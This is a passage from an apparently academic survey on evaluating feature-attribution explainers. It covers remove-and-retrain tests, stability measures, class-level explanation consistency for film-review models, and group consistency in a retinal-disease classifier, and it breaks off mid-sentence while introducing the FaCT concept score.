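All of these measures start with a score for one explanation and average afterwards. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a test that has no single-explanation score at all. Remove and retrain (ROAR) gets round the strangeness of altered images by letting a new model get used to them:

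1. Explain the trained model's output for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels with the average colour, starting with those the explainer ranks highest.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explainer was at finding the useful pixels.

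They repeated this with shares from 10% to 90% and trained five models for each share. A ResNet50 with 76.68% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. After retraining on such images, it reached 63.53%, so most of the drop had come from the images being unfamiliar to the model.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than picking pixels at random, and often worse. Only two explainers, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat random picking. Both combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared by averaging their squares and VarGrad by taking their variance.

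ROAR cannot score a single explanation, so Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their study. It measures the accuracy of a new model trained on all the altered images, so nobody could use it to check Ana's refusal notice. The new model may also make up for what is missing, for example by learning to rely on "clumsy" if someone deleted "dull" from every film review. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until all the interchangeable features are gone, which is why they remove pixels in several stages.

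### How information leaks into the retrained model

The retrained model can also learn from information the test was supposed to hide, such as the shape of the removed region, since a bird-shaped gap still suggests a bird. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that the pattern of removed pixels carried almost as much information about the class as the altered images. Its remedy, ROAD, fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels so that the model can no longer detect where they were. This relies on neighbouring pixels being alike, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that it works only for images.

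ROAR and ROAD share another bias, which *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) exposed by blurring the attribution maps. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't add any to a map. Yet two ways of blurring improved the ROAR result in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and the ROAD result in 76 and 78. The tests seem to give better scores to solid patches than to scattered dots. On a set of bird photographs, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained model with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%, although neither choice used any information about the model.

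This casts some doubt on the original study's two winners, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. Some of these two methods' lead may come from the shape of what they remove. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside the ROAR result.

Negative attributions are another source of leakage. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026) that ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so pixels with large negative attributions survive. These can show part of the object itself. Suppose a photograph shows a kite (the bird), and without its wing the model's raw scores are 2 for kite and 0 for hawk, which gives kite a probability of 0.88. The wing adds 1 to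 kite and 2 to hawk. It is evidence for a kite, but the probability of kite falls to 0.73, so the wing gets a negative attribution. ROAR leaves the wing in the picture, and the retrained model learns to recognise kites by it. The explainer then gets a poor ROAR result even though its attribution was correct.

### Cheaper tests that keep the important pixels

Retraining is also expensive. Hooker and colleagues built 540 altered data sets, which at five trainings each makes 2,700 models. Cai and colleagues address both the cost and the negative attributions with a family of variants:

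| Test | Pixels left in the image | What gets trained | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Lowest-ranked | New model | Low accuracy |
| KEAR (keep and retrain) | Highest-ranked | New model | High accuracy |
| KAFT (keep and fine-tune) | Highest-ranked | Existing model, on part of the data | High accuracy |
| KAFT-C | Highest-ranked | Final layer of the existing model | High accuracy |
| RAFT-C | Smallest attributions, ignoring sign | Final layer of the existing model | Low accuracy |

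KAFT-C uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds that KEAR does, so it is about 100 times faster. It also stays closer to the model being explained, because it changes only the final layer.

On three small image data sets with 90% of the pixels removed, ROAR again scored all the explainers below chance, while the tests that keep the top pixels consistently ranked Integrated Gradients first. Cai and colleagues count this as a success because, in theory, Integrated Gradients should rank first. But that uses a belief about the explainers to judge the test, when the test is supposed to check such beliefs. On ImageNet, they measured the gap between the KAFT-C and RAFT-C accuracy curves, where a wider gap is better. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet50 but only 3.3 on a newer type of network, the Swin Transformer, where it was hardly better than chance. Here they attribute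 the low score to the explainer rather than the test. They may well be right, since a version that adds noise scored about 30 on both networks, but neither case includes an independent check of the test.

Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, but this barely distinguished between the explainers. All the variants still give one accuracy for a whole data set.

### What to report besides the mean

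Suppose two explainers get these faithfulness scores, where higher is better:

| Image | Explainer P | Explainer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Frog 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Frog 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Ship 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ship 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.25 |

P has the higher mean only because of one frog. P's scores range from 0.10 to 0.80, and Q's only from 0.20 to 0.30. A report should therefore give the spread of the individual scores, as a standard deviation or preferably a plot, because a confidence interval for the mean doesn't show it.

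It should also give results by class. P averages 0.50 on frogs and 0.10 on ships, while Q averages 0.275 on frogs and 0.225 on ships, so Q is the better choice for anyone who mainly needs to explain ships. Adding two more ships with the same scores would also put Q ahead on the overall mean, even though neither explainer had changed.

Finally, a report should count how often one explainer beats the other on the same input. Q wins on three of the four images. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, used this kind of count to test the measures themselves. For each text, they compared the scores of a real explainer's explanation and one made from random numbers. Over three data sets and two models, with 8,000 pairs for each combination, the real explanation won about 76% of the time on comprehensiveness and 74% on sufficiency,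 the best two of the six measures. The random explanation still did at least as well on roughly one text in four. These two measures can therefore distinguish a real explainer from noise over thousands of texts, but they give only weak evidence about any one text.

Chan and colleagues assume that a real explanation is nearly always more faithful than a random one. If explainers sometimes fail completely, a measure that scores the random explanation higher is sometimes right. Their results also show why a report should list ties separately from losses. One of the six measures checks only whether removing the top word changes the predicted label, and on that measure the real explanation beat the random one in only 8% to 10% of pairs. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so most of the other pairs were ties.

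Retraining tests can meet part of this standard. Researchers can split the retrained model's accuracy by class and repeat the training to see how much accuracy varies between runs. But these tests don't give each input its own score, so researchers can't count how often one explanation method beats another on the same input.

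## Should an explanation stay the same when the input barely changes?

Stability tests compare the explanations of two nearly identical inputs. A large difference counts against the explainer, on the assumption that the model treats both inputs similarly. That assumption is sometimes false, so a low stability score can be hard to interpret.

### How a stability test works

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect attacks on networks of connected devices, uses a careful version of the test:

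1. Make altered copies. The researchers took 100 traffic records, half of them benign, and made ten copies of each by slightly changing nine continuous measurements. They scaled the changes to 1% of each measurement's interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of its values.
2. Check that the prediction holds. They kept at most five copies per record and model, and only those with the same predicted class and a similar confidence.
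3. Explain the original and each copy with the same explainer.
4. Measure the distance between the two explanations.

Two formulas for the last step have become standard. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz measure, the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max over copies x′ within ε of x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

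Here e(x) is the explanation of x, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

Max-sensitivity(x) = max over copies x′ within r of x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖

Lower values are better for both L and max-sensitivity. For Ana's lender, the SHAP values change fastest with credit history, by 5 points per year, so L is 5, and max-sensitivity within a radius of 0.1 is 0.5. If the lender recorded history in months, L would fall to 3, the rate of change with debt, even though the explanations would be no steadier. Scaling each change to the feature's usual spread, as in the traffic study, avoids this problem. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of L is ideal, and they use it only to compare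 explainers.

### Noise, worst cases, shifts and paraphrases

The simplest alteration is random noise. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added it to pictures of handwritten digits, the classifier's confidence barely changed, but the maps from several explainers changed greatly. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input, was among the worst. The researchers then searched for the small alteration that changed the explanation most. For one photograph of a bull mastiff, they found a copy that looks the same to the eye and gets almost the same probability (0.7307 instead of 0.7308) but has a clearly different gradient map.

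Random noise can miss such copies because an image can change in so many directions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an explanation is sensitive in only one direction, a random step of length 1 typically moves about 1/√150,528, or 0.003, along it. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore adds a search that repeatedly adjusts the copy to make the two explanations differ more. On ImageNet, the paper's proposed explainer had the lowest worst-case scores on every network tested, about 90 times better on average than the next best.

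Worst-case tests make sense where somebody might tamper with the input to produce a misleading explanation. For ordinary measurement error, an average over randomly perturbed copies of the input is more relevant. Subhash and colleagues point out that a few isolated bad points can determine the maximum used in a worst-case test.

Another test adds the same constant to every pixel in a way that leaves the model's output unchanged. Gradient-times-input can fail this test. If a pixel's value rises from 0.2 to 1.2 while its gradient stays at 0.5, its attribution rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

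Researchers test stability on text by swapping or removing words, because text has no equivalent of a tiny change in brightness. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, mask words, delete them or replace them with synonyms, and average the change in each word's score. They tried five explainers on five language models, and a method that displays the model's attention weights was the most stable. Sakib and colleagues use paraphrases to check their measure of similarity within a class.

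Mersha and colleagues' formula, as written, can count a change even when the explanation is the same in every way that matters. If "dull, clumsy film" becomes "boring, clumsy film" and "boring" gets the same 0.25 that "dull" had, the formula still counts the whole 0.25 as a change because "dull" is missing from the copy.

### Why a stability score can be low

A low score has three common causes besides an explainer that reacts too strongly to a small change, and each needs a different check.

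| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The explainer is noisy | Explain the same input repeatedly |
| The distance measure is unsuitable | Compare the same explanations with several measures |
| The model relies on different features for the copy | Test both explanations for faithfulness, or compare the model's internal states |

If two runs on the same input give different explanations, the difference comes from noise in the explainer. A stability test should therefore compare the distance between the explanations for the original input and its altered copy with the distance between explanations from repeated runs on the same input. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few researchers explicitly consider repeatability.

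Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four data sets, which gave every feature a spread of scores instead of one number. They then measured how separate the spreads of different features are, from 0 for identical spreads to 1 for no overlap. For example, Ana's true values might be −40 for history and −30 for debt, with normally distributed noise added in each run. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the separation is 0.81. If the standard deviation is 10, the separation falls to 0.55, so the order of her two main reasons is less certain.

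Their summary score is the number of top features that stay clearly separated. With a random forest as the model, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74% of inputs in the heart disease data set and on at least 96% in each of the other three. DiCE, which works from counterfactual examples (altered inputs that get a different prediction), did badly. In one data set, random scores did at least as well as DiCE on 82% of inputs. A low score can also mean that two features are about equally important, in which case no explainer should rank one firmly above the other.

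*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) tested separately how randomness in the explainer and in model training affected explanations. The models predicted whether students in four online courses would pass, and the explainer looked for small changes that would reverse the prediction. Running the explainer five times on one model, for the same 100 students per course, changed the importance scores only slightly. Training the model five times from different random starting points changed them a lot, so repeating only the explainer's run would have missed most of the variation.

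*Beyond Detection Accuracy* reports four measures of similarity or change. Two hypothetical changes to Ana's explanation show why one measure isn't enough. The original explanation gives income a value of −10, debt −30 and history −40.

| Measure | All values halved (−5, −15, −20) | Top two swapped (−10, −36, −34) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.99 |
| Rank correlation of absolute values | 1 | 0.5 |
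| Overlap of the top feature (Jaccard) | 1 | 0 |
| Total change ÷ total size of original | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Three of the measures do not detect the first change, but it matters to anyone who reads the values as points. The second barely affects cosine similarity, but it would change the reason given on a refusal notice that has room for only one. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) similarly distinguishes straight-line distance, which captures the absolute change, from cosine distance, which emphasises relative importance. The choice of measure should depend on what the reader will do with the explanation.

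Checking the predicted class removes some of the unsuitable copies, which can be a large share of the total. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to copies of an image, and the classifier got about half of them wrong. With noise of up to 0.06, it got 85% wrong. A test that includes such copies measures the classifier's weakness as well as the explainer's.

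Kiourti and colleagues instead train a small image generator for each input that produces similar-looking copies with a similar raw score for the predicted class. They compared a well-trained and a badly trained model on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and chest X-rays. An older stability measure ranked the explainers differently for the two models. On CIFAR-10, for example, it put Integrated Gradients last for the good model but fourth for the bad one. Their new measure gave the same ranking for both models.

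They take this as evidence that their measure reflects the explainer and not the model. That may be partly right, but the measure uses plain straight-line distance, so an explainer whose attributions are always small would tend to score well on any model, and the steady ranking could reflect that difference in scale.

Even a perfectly matched output doesn't guarantee that the model relied on the same features.

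### Two applicants and a decision tree

Suppose a lender uses a simple decision tree. It approves applicants under 30 if they earn at least $40,000, whatever their debt, and applicants aged 30 or over if they owe at most $25,000, whatever their income. The lender refuses two applicants, aged 29 and 31, who each earn $35,000 and owe $30,000.

The younger applicant would get the loan if their income rose to the average of $50,000, but reducing their debt would make no difference. The older applicant would get it if their debt fell to the average of $20,000, but raising their income would make no difference. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the attributions for income and debt are (−1, 0) for the 29-year-old and (0, −1) for the 31-year-old. Both attributions are exactly right, but their cosine similarity is 0.

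The distance between them is √2, or 1.41. Dividing it by the two-year age gap gives 0.71. With ages of 29.99 and 30.01, the same calculation gives 71, and the ratio grows without limit as the ages approach 30. Max-sensitivity stays at 1.41, which is still a poor score for a faultless explanation. *ExSum* (2022) makes the same point with inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 to a tree that splits at 3, and concludes that stability generally conflicts with correctness.

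Each explanation can be tested at its own input by changing that applicant's income and debt, as above. If both explanations pass, the difference between them comes from the model. Checking the output doesn't help, because the lender refuses both applicants with the same score. The generator used by Kiourti and colleagues could also accept such a pair.

Some researchers object to the assumption that similar inputs need similar explanations. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, report an argument by Ju and colleagues that it is risky to base a test of faithfulness on this assumption. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) suggests that an unstable explanation may simply reflect how the model's decision boundary varies from place to place.

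### A perfect score for saying nothing

The opposite error, a stable explanation that doesn't reflect the model, is just as easy to produce. An explainer that returns Ana's three numbers for everybody is perfectly stable, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation is the best possible by their own measure. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020), a paper on detecting Android malware, notes that an edge detector, whose output does change with the input, can also score very highly even though it ignores the model.

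Combining stability with other measures doesn't always solve the problem. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, examined a score for image explanations with three components:

- Coherency: multiply the image by its own attribution map, explain the result, and correlate the new map with the old one.
- Simplicity: one minus the average value of the map.
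- Confidence kept: one minus the relative loss of confidence when the model sees the multiplied image.

The total is the harmonic mean of the three. Multiplying an image by a map that is 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels just dims the image. If the model stays equally confident and the explanation method returns the same map for the dimmed image, the score is 3/(1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.75 out of 1. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, this nearly uniform map scored about as well as real explanations. Replacing the third component with ROAD, applied without retraining, lowered its score.

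### Replies in defence of stability

Defenders of stability can accept the decision tree and still want stable explanations because, as Subhash and colleagues observe, users often assume an explanation also applies to similar inputs. If the 29-year-old passes on the advice to earn more to a friend of 31, the friend will waste the effort. *ExSum* treats stability as part of understandability, since erratic explanations make general patterns harder to find.

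*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites Hancox-Li's argument that explanations of similar inputs shouldn't differ radically, because radical differences would make the explanations harder to justify. The paper also raises a concern about fairness. If two nearly identical applicants are refused, and one is told to earn $2,000 more while the other is told to earn $10,000 more, the second has a reasonable complaint.

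Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including influences that vary between similar inputs. Someone using the model to learn about the world should concentrate on features it uses consistently, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want explanations for this purpose to be even more stable than the model. Such explanations seem poorly suited to a refusal notice, which has to state the lender's actual reasons.

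Another reply is to change what the test divides by. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) compares the percentage change in the explanation with the percentage change in the input, in the model's output or in its internal representation (the values computed in its hidden layers). The internal version works best for the tree. If we write the under-30 branch as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1), the two applicants' internal states are 1.41 apart, as are their explanations, so the plain ratio is 1 however close their ages are. Dividing by the change in output would be worse, because that change is zero. But the internal version requires access to the model, and in a large network a change in the hidden values needn't mean that the model used different features.

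Smoothing can make explanations more stable. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the input. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that it cut the max-sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, so stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. Raw gradients can fluctuate more than the model's output does, and averaging removes some of this extra fluctuation. On CIFAR-10, infidelity fell less, from 15.99 to 13.94, and max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

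Kiourti and colleagues got a less favourable result for SmoothGrad, which was their second most stable explainer but had the lowest faithfulness. They measured faithfulness with faithfulness correlation rather than infidelity, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, L is at most the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the noisy copies. Doubling σ halves this limit, so a researcher can guarantee more stability just by averaging over a wider area. Suppose an explainer for the tree averages over everyone within three years of the applicant's age. At 29, two-thirds of that range is below 30, so the attributions become (−0.67, −0.33), and at 31 they become (−0.33, −0.67). Cosine similarity rises from 0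 to 0.8, but each applicant's explanation now includes a reason that played no part in the refusal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the real tension as between faithfulness at a point and average faithfulness around it.

For the two applicants, it would be better to keep the sharp explanations and add that the rule changes at 30. That would warn them not to generalise, and neither would get a false reason.

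### How people react to inconsistent explanations

Swamy interviewed 20 experts in learning science about models that predict how students will do. Five took part in pilot interviews, and the other 15 rated the importance of consistent explanations from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.66 when they imagined tutoring one student, 4.53 when teaching a class of 30, and 4.8 when running a school.

They then judged three cases in which two sources disagreed about a student. In the first, the sources made the same prediction for slightly different reasons. In the second, the reasons were completely different, and in the third, the predictions differed too. Each participant saw the cases twice, once with two human teaching assistants as the sources and once with two equally accurate models with the same design. Swamy told the participants that the models had the same information as the assistants.

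Trust in the assistants stayed about the same across the three cases, but trust in the models fell and had already dropped considerably in the second case, where only the reasons differed. All 15 participants found it believable that two assistants would agree about a struggling student for different reasons, but three couldn't imagine two models with the same design doing so. Swamy's own experiment with retrained models shows that this happens easily.

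Participants also seemed to favour reasons they could act on. In the second case, 11 of the 15 trusted the assistant who gave the more practical reasons. A practical reason isn't necessarily the one the model used, so this preference could lead people to trust an unfaithful explanation.

The sample is small, and the participants compared two sources describing the same student rather than one model's explanations of two nearly identical students. The interviews show that unexplained disagreement can make people trust a model less, but not how the 29-year-old and the 31-year-old would react if the lender told them about the rule.

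## Should inputs of the same class get similar explanations?

A stability test compares an input with a near-copy of itself. Some researchers also compare inputs that share only a class, such as two refused loan applicants or two favourable film reviews. They expect a model that classifies reviews on sound grounds to use the same grounds for every favourable review. The cases of Ana and Ben show that this can be too much to expect. The lender refused them for different reasons, and the cosine similarity of their SHAP values was only 0.19, although the values were perfectly accurate.

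### A similarity score for film reviews

Sakib and colleagues turned this expectation into a measure in April 2026. They call it the Explanation Stability Score (ESS), although it measures class-level consistency and not stability. It is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of two texts with the same label:

ESS = average over same-label pairs (x, x′) of φ(x) · φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ × ‖φ(x′)‖)

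Here φ(x) is the list of SHAP values for text x. The two texts in a pair have the same true label or, if the data set has no true labels, the same predicted label.

They tested three language models on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. BERT and RoBERTa have 110 million and 125 million parameters, while DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT with 66 million. After scoring the original texts, they replaced roughly one word in five with a synonym from the WordNet dictionary and scored the altered texts. The results on the test data were:

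| Model | Reviews | ESS, original | ESS, with synonyms | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 0.110 | 0.095 | 14% |
| BERT | IMDB | 0.149 | 0.134 | 10% |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 10% |
| RoBERTa | IMDB | 0.189 | 0.170 | 10% |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 13% |
| DistilBERT | IMDB | 0.012 | 0.010 | 15% |

The score also fell on the training texts, so all twelve comparisons went the same way. Sakib and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa's explanations are the most consistent and that BERT offers a good balance of consistency and fidelity. They also think ESS can show when a model strays from its intended objectives, but they didn't test it on a model with a known fault, such as one that had learned to rely on a planted word that gives away the label.

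The synonym experiment compares altered reviews with each other, then compares their average similarity with that of the originals. It does not test stability, because it never compares a review with its own altered copy. Every explanation could change completely without affecting the ESS, as long as the explanations in each class all changed in the same way.

### Which word goes with which?

Cosine similarity only makes sense if the entries of the two lists match up. Ana's and Ben's entries do, because each list has one number for income, one for debt and one for history. Two reviews have different words in different places, and Sakib and colleagues give no rule for lining them up.

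How the tester matches words between inputs can decide the result. Suppose the SHAP values for "a great film" are (0, 0.6, 0.1) and those for "great acting throughout" are (0.6, 0.1, 0). In both reviews, "great" has by far the largest value. If the tester matches words by position, "great" in the first review is compared with "acting" in the second, and the cosine similarity is 0.06/0.37 = 0.16. If the tester matches identical words and gives missing words the value 0, the similarity is 0.36/0.37 = 0.97.

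Sakib and colleagues pad or cut their texts to a standard length, which would make it easy to compare explanations by position, but they don't say that they did. Matching by word or by position could also produce part of the fall in similarity after synonym replacement. If values are matched by word, changing "great" to "superb" in just one of the two reviews lowers the similarity from 0.97 to 0, even if the model treats the two words identically. If they are matched by position, a one-word swap keeps them aligned, but changing "film" to "motion picture" shifts every later value by one place.

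Some kinds of data don't have this problem. *Building trust in deep learning-based immune response predictors with interpretable explanations* (Borole and Rajan, 2024) studies models that predict whether a protein fragment will bind to a molecule that displays such fragments to the immune system. Every fragment in the data has nine amino acids, so every explanation has nine numbers, and a given position means the same thing each time. In one example, SHAP picks out the second and ninth positions for all the models.

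Borole and Rajan don't expect all binding fragments to have similar explanations, either. They sort these fragments into clusters and compare the distance between explanations within a cluster with the distance between clusters. The clusters allow for a class with several typical patterns, and the comparison provides a reference point that ESS lacks.

### How solid are the numbers?

Random noise in the explainer lowers ESS, as Sakib and colleagues acknowledge. They limited SHAP to 100 evaluations of the model per text, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* found that explainers using a similar number ranked words very differently from one run to the next. If unrelated noise makes up half of the squared length of each list of SHAP values, the cosine similarity falls to about half its true value, so an ESS of 0.11 could reflect a true similarity of 0.22. Explaining the same texts several times would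 show how large this effect is. Dembinsky and colleagues list eleven publications that propose such a check, either by counting identical explanations across runs or by measuring how much the explanations vary.

The pairs also overlap. A class with 100 texts has 4,950 pairs, but each text appears in 99 of them, so one odd review affects 99 similarities. Sakib and colleagues report a t-test on 200 samples for BERT's fall on SST-2, with a p-value of 0.021, but don't say whether a sample is a text or a pair. Treating overlapping pairs as independent in a t-test usually makes the result look more certain than it is. Resampling whole texts, keeping each original together with its altered version, and recomputing the ESS each time would be safer.

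Sakib and colleagues report a fidelity score alongside ESS, but they describe it in two different ways. The first is the fall in the predicted class's probability after masking the five most important features, and the second is a correlation between the sum of the top five SHAP values and the model's raw output. RoBERTa's fidelity on the SST-2 test data was 0.0025, which would mean either that masking the five features lowers the probability by a quarter of a percentage point or that the sums and the outputs are almost uncorrelated. They suspect a numerical problem and suggest normalising the sums, but that could only help with the correlation. Under either description, there is little reason to believe that the SHAP values describe RoBERTa well, so its high ESS is hard to interpret.

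They also describe DistilBERT's explanations as more robust to paraphrasing. Its score fell least in absolute terms, by 0.002 at most, but it was close to zero to begin with. In relative terms, it fell by 13% to 15% across the four sets of texts, compared with 10% to 14% for BERT and 9% to 10% for RoBERTa. They attribute DistilBERT's low score to the model's small size, which they think makes its explanations simpler and less variable between texts, but less variable explanations would raise the ESS.

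### What would a high or low score mean?

Suppose the members of a class get their label for k different reasons, which are equally common and share no features, and every explanation correctly identifies the reason that applied. Two members picked at random have the same reason with probability 1/k. Their explanations have a similarity of 1 if the reasons match and 0 otherwise, so the ESS is 1/k. For example, the lender's decision tree refuses younger applicants for low income and older ones for high debt. If it refused equal numbers for each reason, the ESS would be 0.5 even though every explanation was correct.

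BERT's score of 0.110 is about what a perfectly explained classifier would get with nine such reasons. People praise films for many more than nine reasons, so a score this low doesn't indicate a fault. Sakib and colleagues found a lower ESS for positive reviews than for negative ones and took this as a sign of unreliable reasoning about positive reviews. The positive reviews could equally have been more varied.

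Scaling each explanation in a class to length 1 and averaging them shows how small these scores are, without comparing every pair. With many texts, the ESS of the class is approximately the squared length of this average. The length itself is the average similarity between a single explanation and the class as a whole, so an ESS of 0.110 corresponds to a similarity of 0.33, and DistilBERT's 0.006 to a similarity of 0.08.

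A model's mistakes can also lower the score. Suppose the SHAP values measure each word's contribution to "positive", and the model misreads a positive review as negative. Most of that review's values will be negative, so they will point away from those of the other positive reviews. ESS therefore partly measures the model's accuracy when the paired inputs share a true label.

A high score is just as ambiguous. If every favourable review in a collection ended with "10/10" and the model relied on nothing else, the explanations would be almost identical when matched by word. The ESS would be close to 1, as it would be for a model that relied on sound features shared by the whole class. Someone has to look at the features with high values to tell the two models apart. The high score could also come from the explainer, since one that gives every input the same explanation would get an ESS of 1.

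Comparing texts from different classes would help show how much the explanations depend on the class. Suppose the explanations for two reviews with the same label have an average similarity of 0.11. If the average for two reviews with different labels is 0.10, the explanations have very little to do with the class, but if it is −0.11, they have a lot to do with it. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, describes a related requirement that explanations should differ between target classes, so that the evidence for "car" and the evidence for "dog" lie in different parts of an image.

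*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) had already proposed a test that takes the other classes into account. Inputs with the same predicted class should have explanations in the same cluster. This is less strict than requiring high similarity, but the lender with the decision tree would still fail, because the explanations for its refused applicants form two clusters.

How similar the explanations should be also depends on how broad the class is. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question "Why husky?" from "Why dog?". An answer to the first should emphasise the distinctive fur pattern or the blue eyes, while an answer to the second should emphasise features that dogs share. Photographs of a husky and a shih-tzu could therefore have similar explanations for "dog" but quite different ones for their breeds. A label like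 "positive review" is broad, like "dog", but the words that justify it vary far more than the shape of a dog does.

### The same disease in different groups of patients

Comparing groups can be useful even where individual explanations vary, for instance to check whether a medical model uses the same evidence for everybody. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, tried this with a model that screens retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They trained a ResNet50 to separate healthy eyes from diseased ones, using 90,595 images with disease grades from 0 (healthy) to 4.

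The model worked better for some groups than for others. It detected 77% of the diseased eyes among patients of Indian origin but only 54% among Caucasian patients. To find out whether it also looked at different parts of the retina, Djoumessi and Berens made heat maps for the images it had classified correctly. They scaled each map to add up to 1, averaged the maps of each ethnic group, and compared the averages:

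ECS(g, h) = 1 − JS(average map of group g, average map of group h)

ECS is the Explanation Consistency Score. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Each group's score is its average ECS with the other four groups.

The five groups scored between 0.89 and 0.92 with the explainer Score-CAM and between 0.85 and 0.88 with SmoothGradCAM++. Detection rates differed much more, and the groups for which the model worked best did not have the highest ECS. ECS and detection rate were negatively correlated (−0.80 for Score-CAM and −0.60 for SmoothGradCAM++), but with only five groups neither correlation was statistically significant.

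Some groups had more advanced disease than others, which could have affected the maps, so Djoumessi and Berens repeated the comparison separately for grades 1 and 2. With Score-CAM, the groups scored 0.79 to 0.87 for grade 1 and 0.87 to 0.90 for grade 2. Djoumessi and Berens suggest that the model's attention is more consistent in grade 2 because the damage is easier to see.

Sample size may also play a part, since an average of a few maps is noisier than an average of many, and noise lowers the ECS. Asian patients had the lowest score for grade 1, and the whole data set has only 321 grade 1 images from them. About 48 of those would be in the 15% set aside for testing, minus any the model got wrong. Latin American patients, who generally had the highest scores, had about 870. But Asian patients had a similar number of grade 2 images and scored 0.87 on that grade, so sample size is unlikely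 to be the whole explanation unless the model missed many more of the grade 1 cases.

Average maps can agree closely even when individual patients' maps differ greatly. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the patients have all their evidence on the left of the retina and half have it all on the right. Both average maps are then split evenly between left and right, and the ECS is 1. Yet each patient's map has a similarity of only 0.69 with the group average, and two patients with evidence on opposite sides have a similarity of 0.

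The real maps varied more than that. The average similarity between a patient's map and the group's average map was 0.53 to 0.57 with Score-CAM and 0.43 to 0.50 with SmoothGradCAM++. Djoumessi and Berens note that the variation was about the same in every group, and their conclusion that a difference in variation is unlikely to explain the high ECS seems right. Still, we can't tell much from an ECS of 0.9 about whether two particular patients with the same grade get similar explanations. The score would also be easier to interpret alongside the ECS for two random halves of the same group, which would show how high it can go when there is no real difference.

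Djoumessi and Berens acknowledge a more serious limitation for assessing fairness. They compare only correct classifications, which excludes the diseased eyes that the model missed. It missed 46% of diseased eyes among Caucasian patients and 23% among patients of Indian origin. If the model relies on the wrong part of the image for some patients, it probably does so in these missed cases.

### Comparing concepts across images

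Researchers can compare the components of explanations instead of whole explanations. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is an image classifier that breaks its internal values down into concepts, which are patterns such as a wheel, a helmet or the colour yellow. Each class score is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions. All classes share the same concepts, so the wheel concept can contribute to both "school bus" and "sports car".

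This makes it possible to ask whether a concept means the same thing wherever it appears. Two wheels will rarely be in the same place, so comparing heat maps pixel by pixel would run into the same trouble as comparing reviews word by word. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues get round this with DINOv2, a separate image model that turns each part of a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. Their C²-score works as follows:

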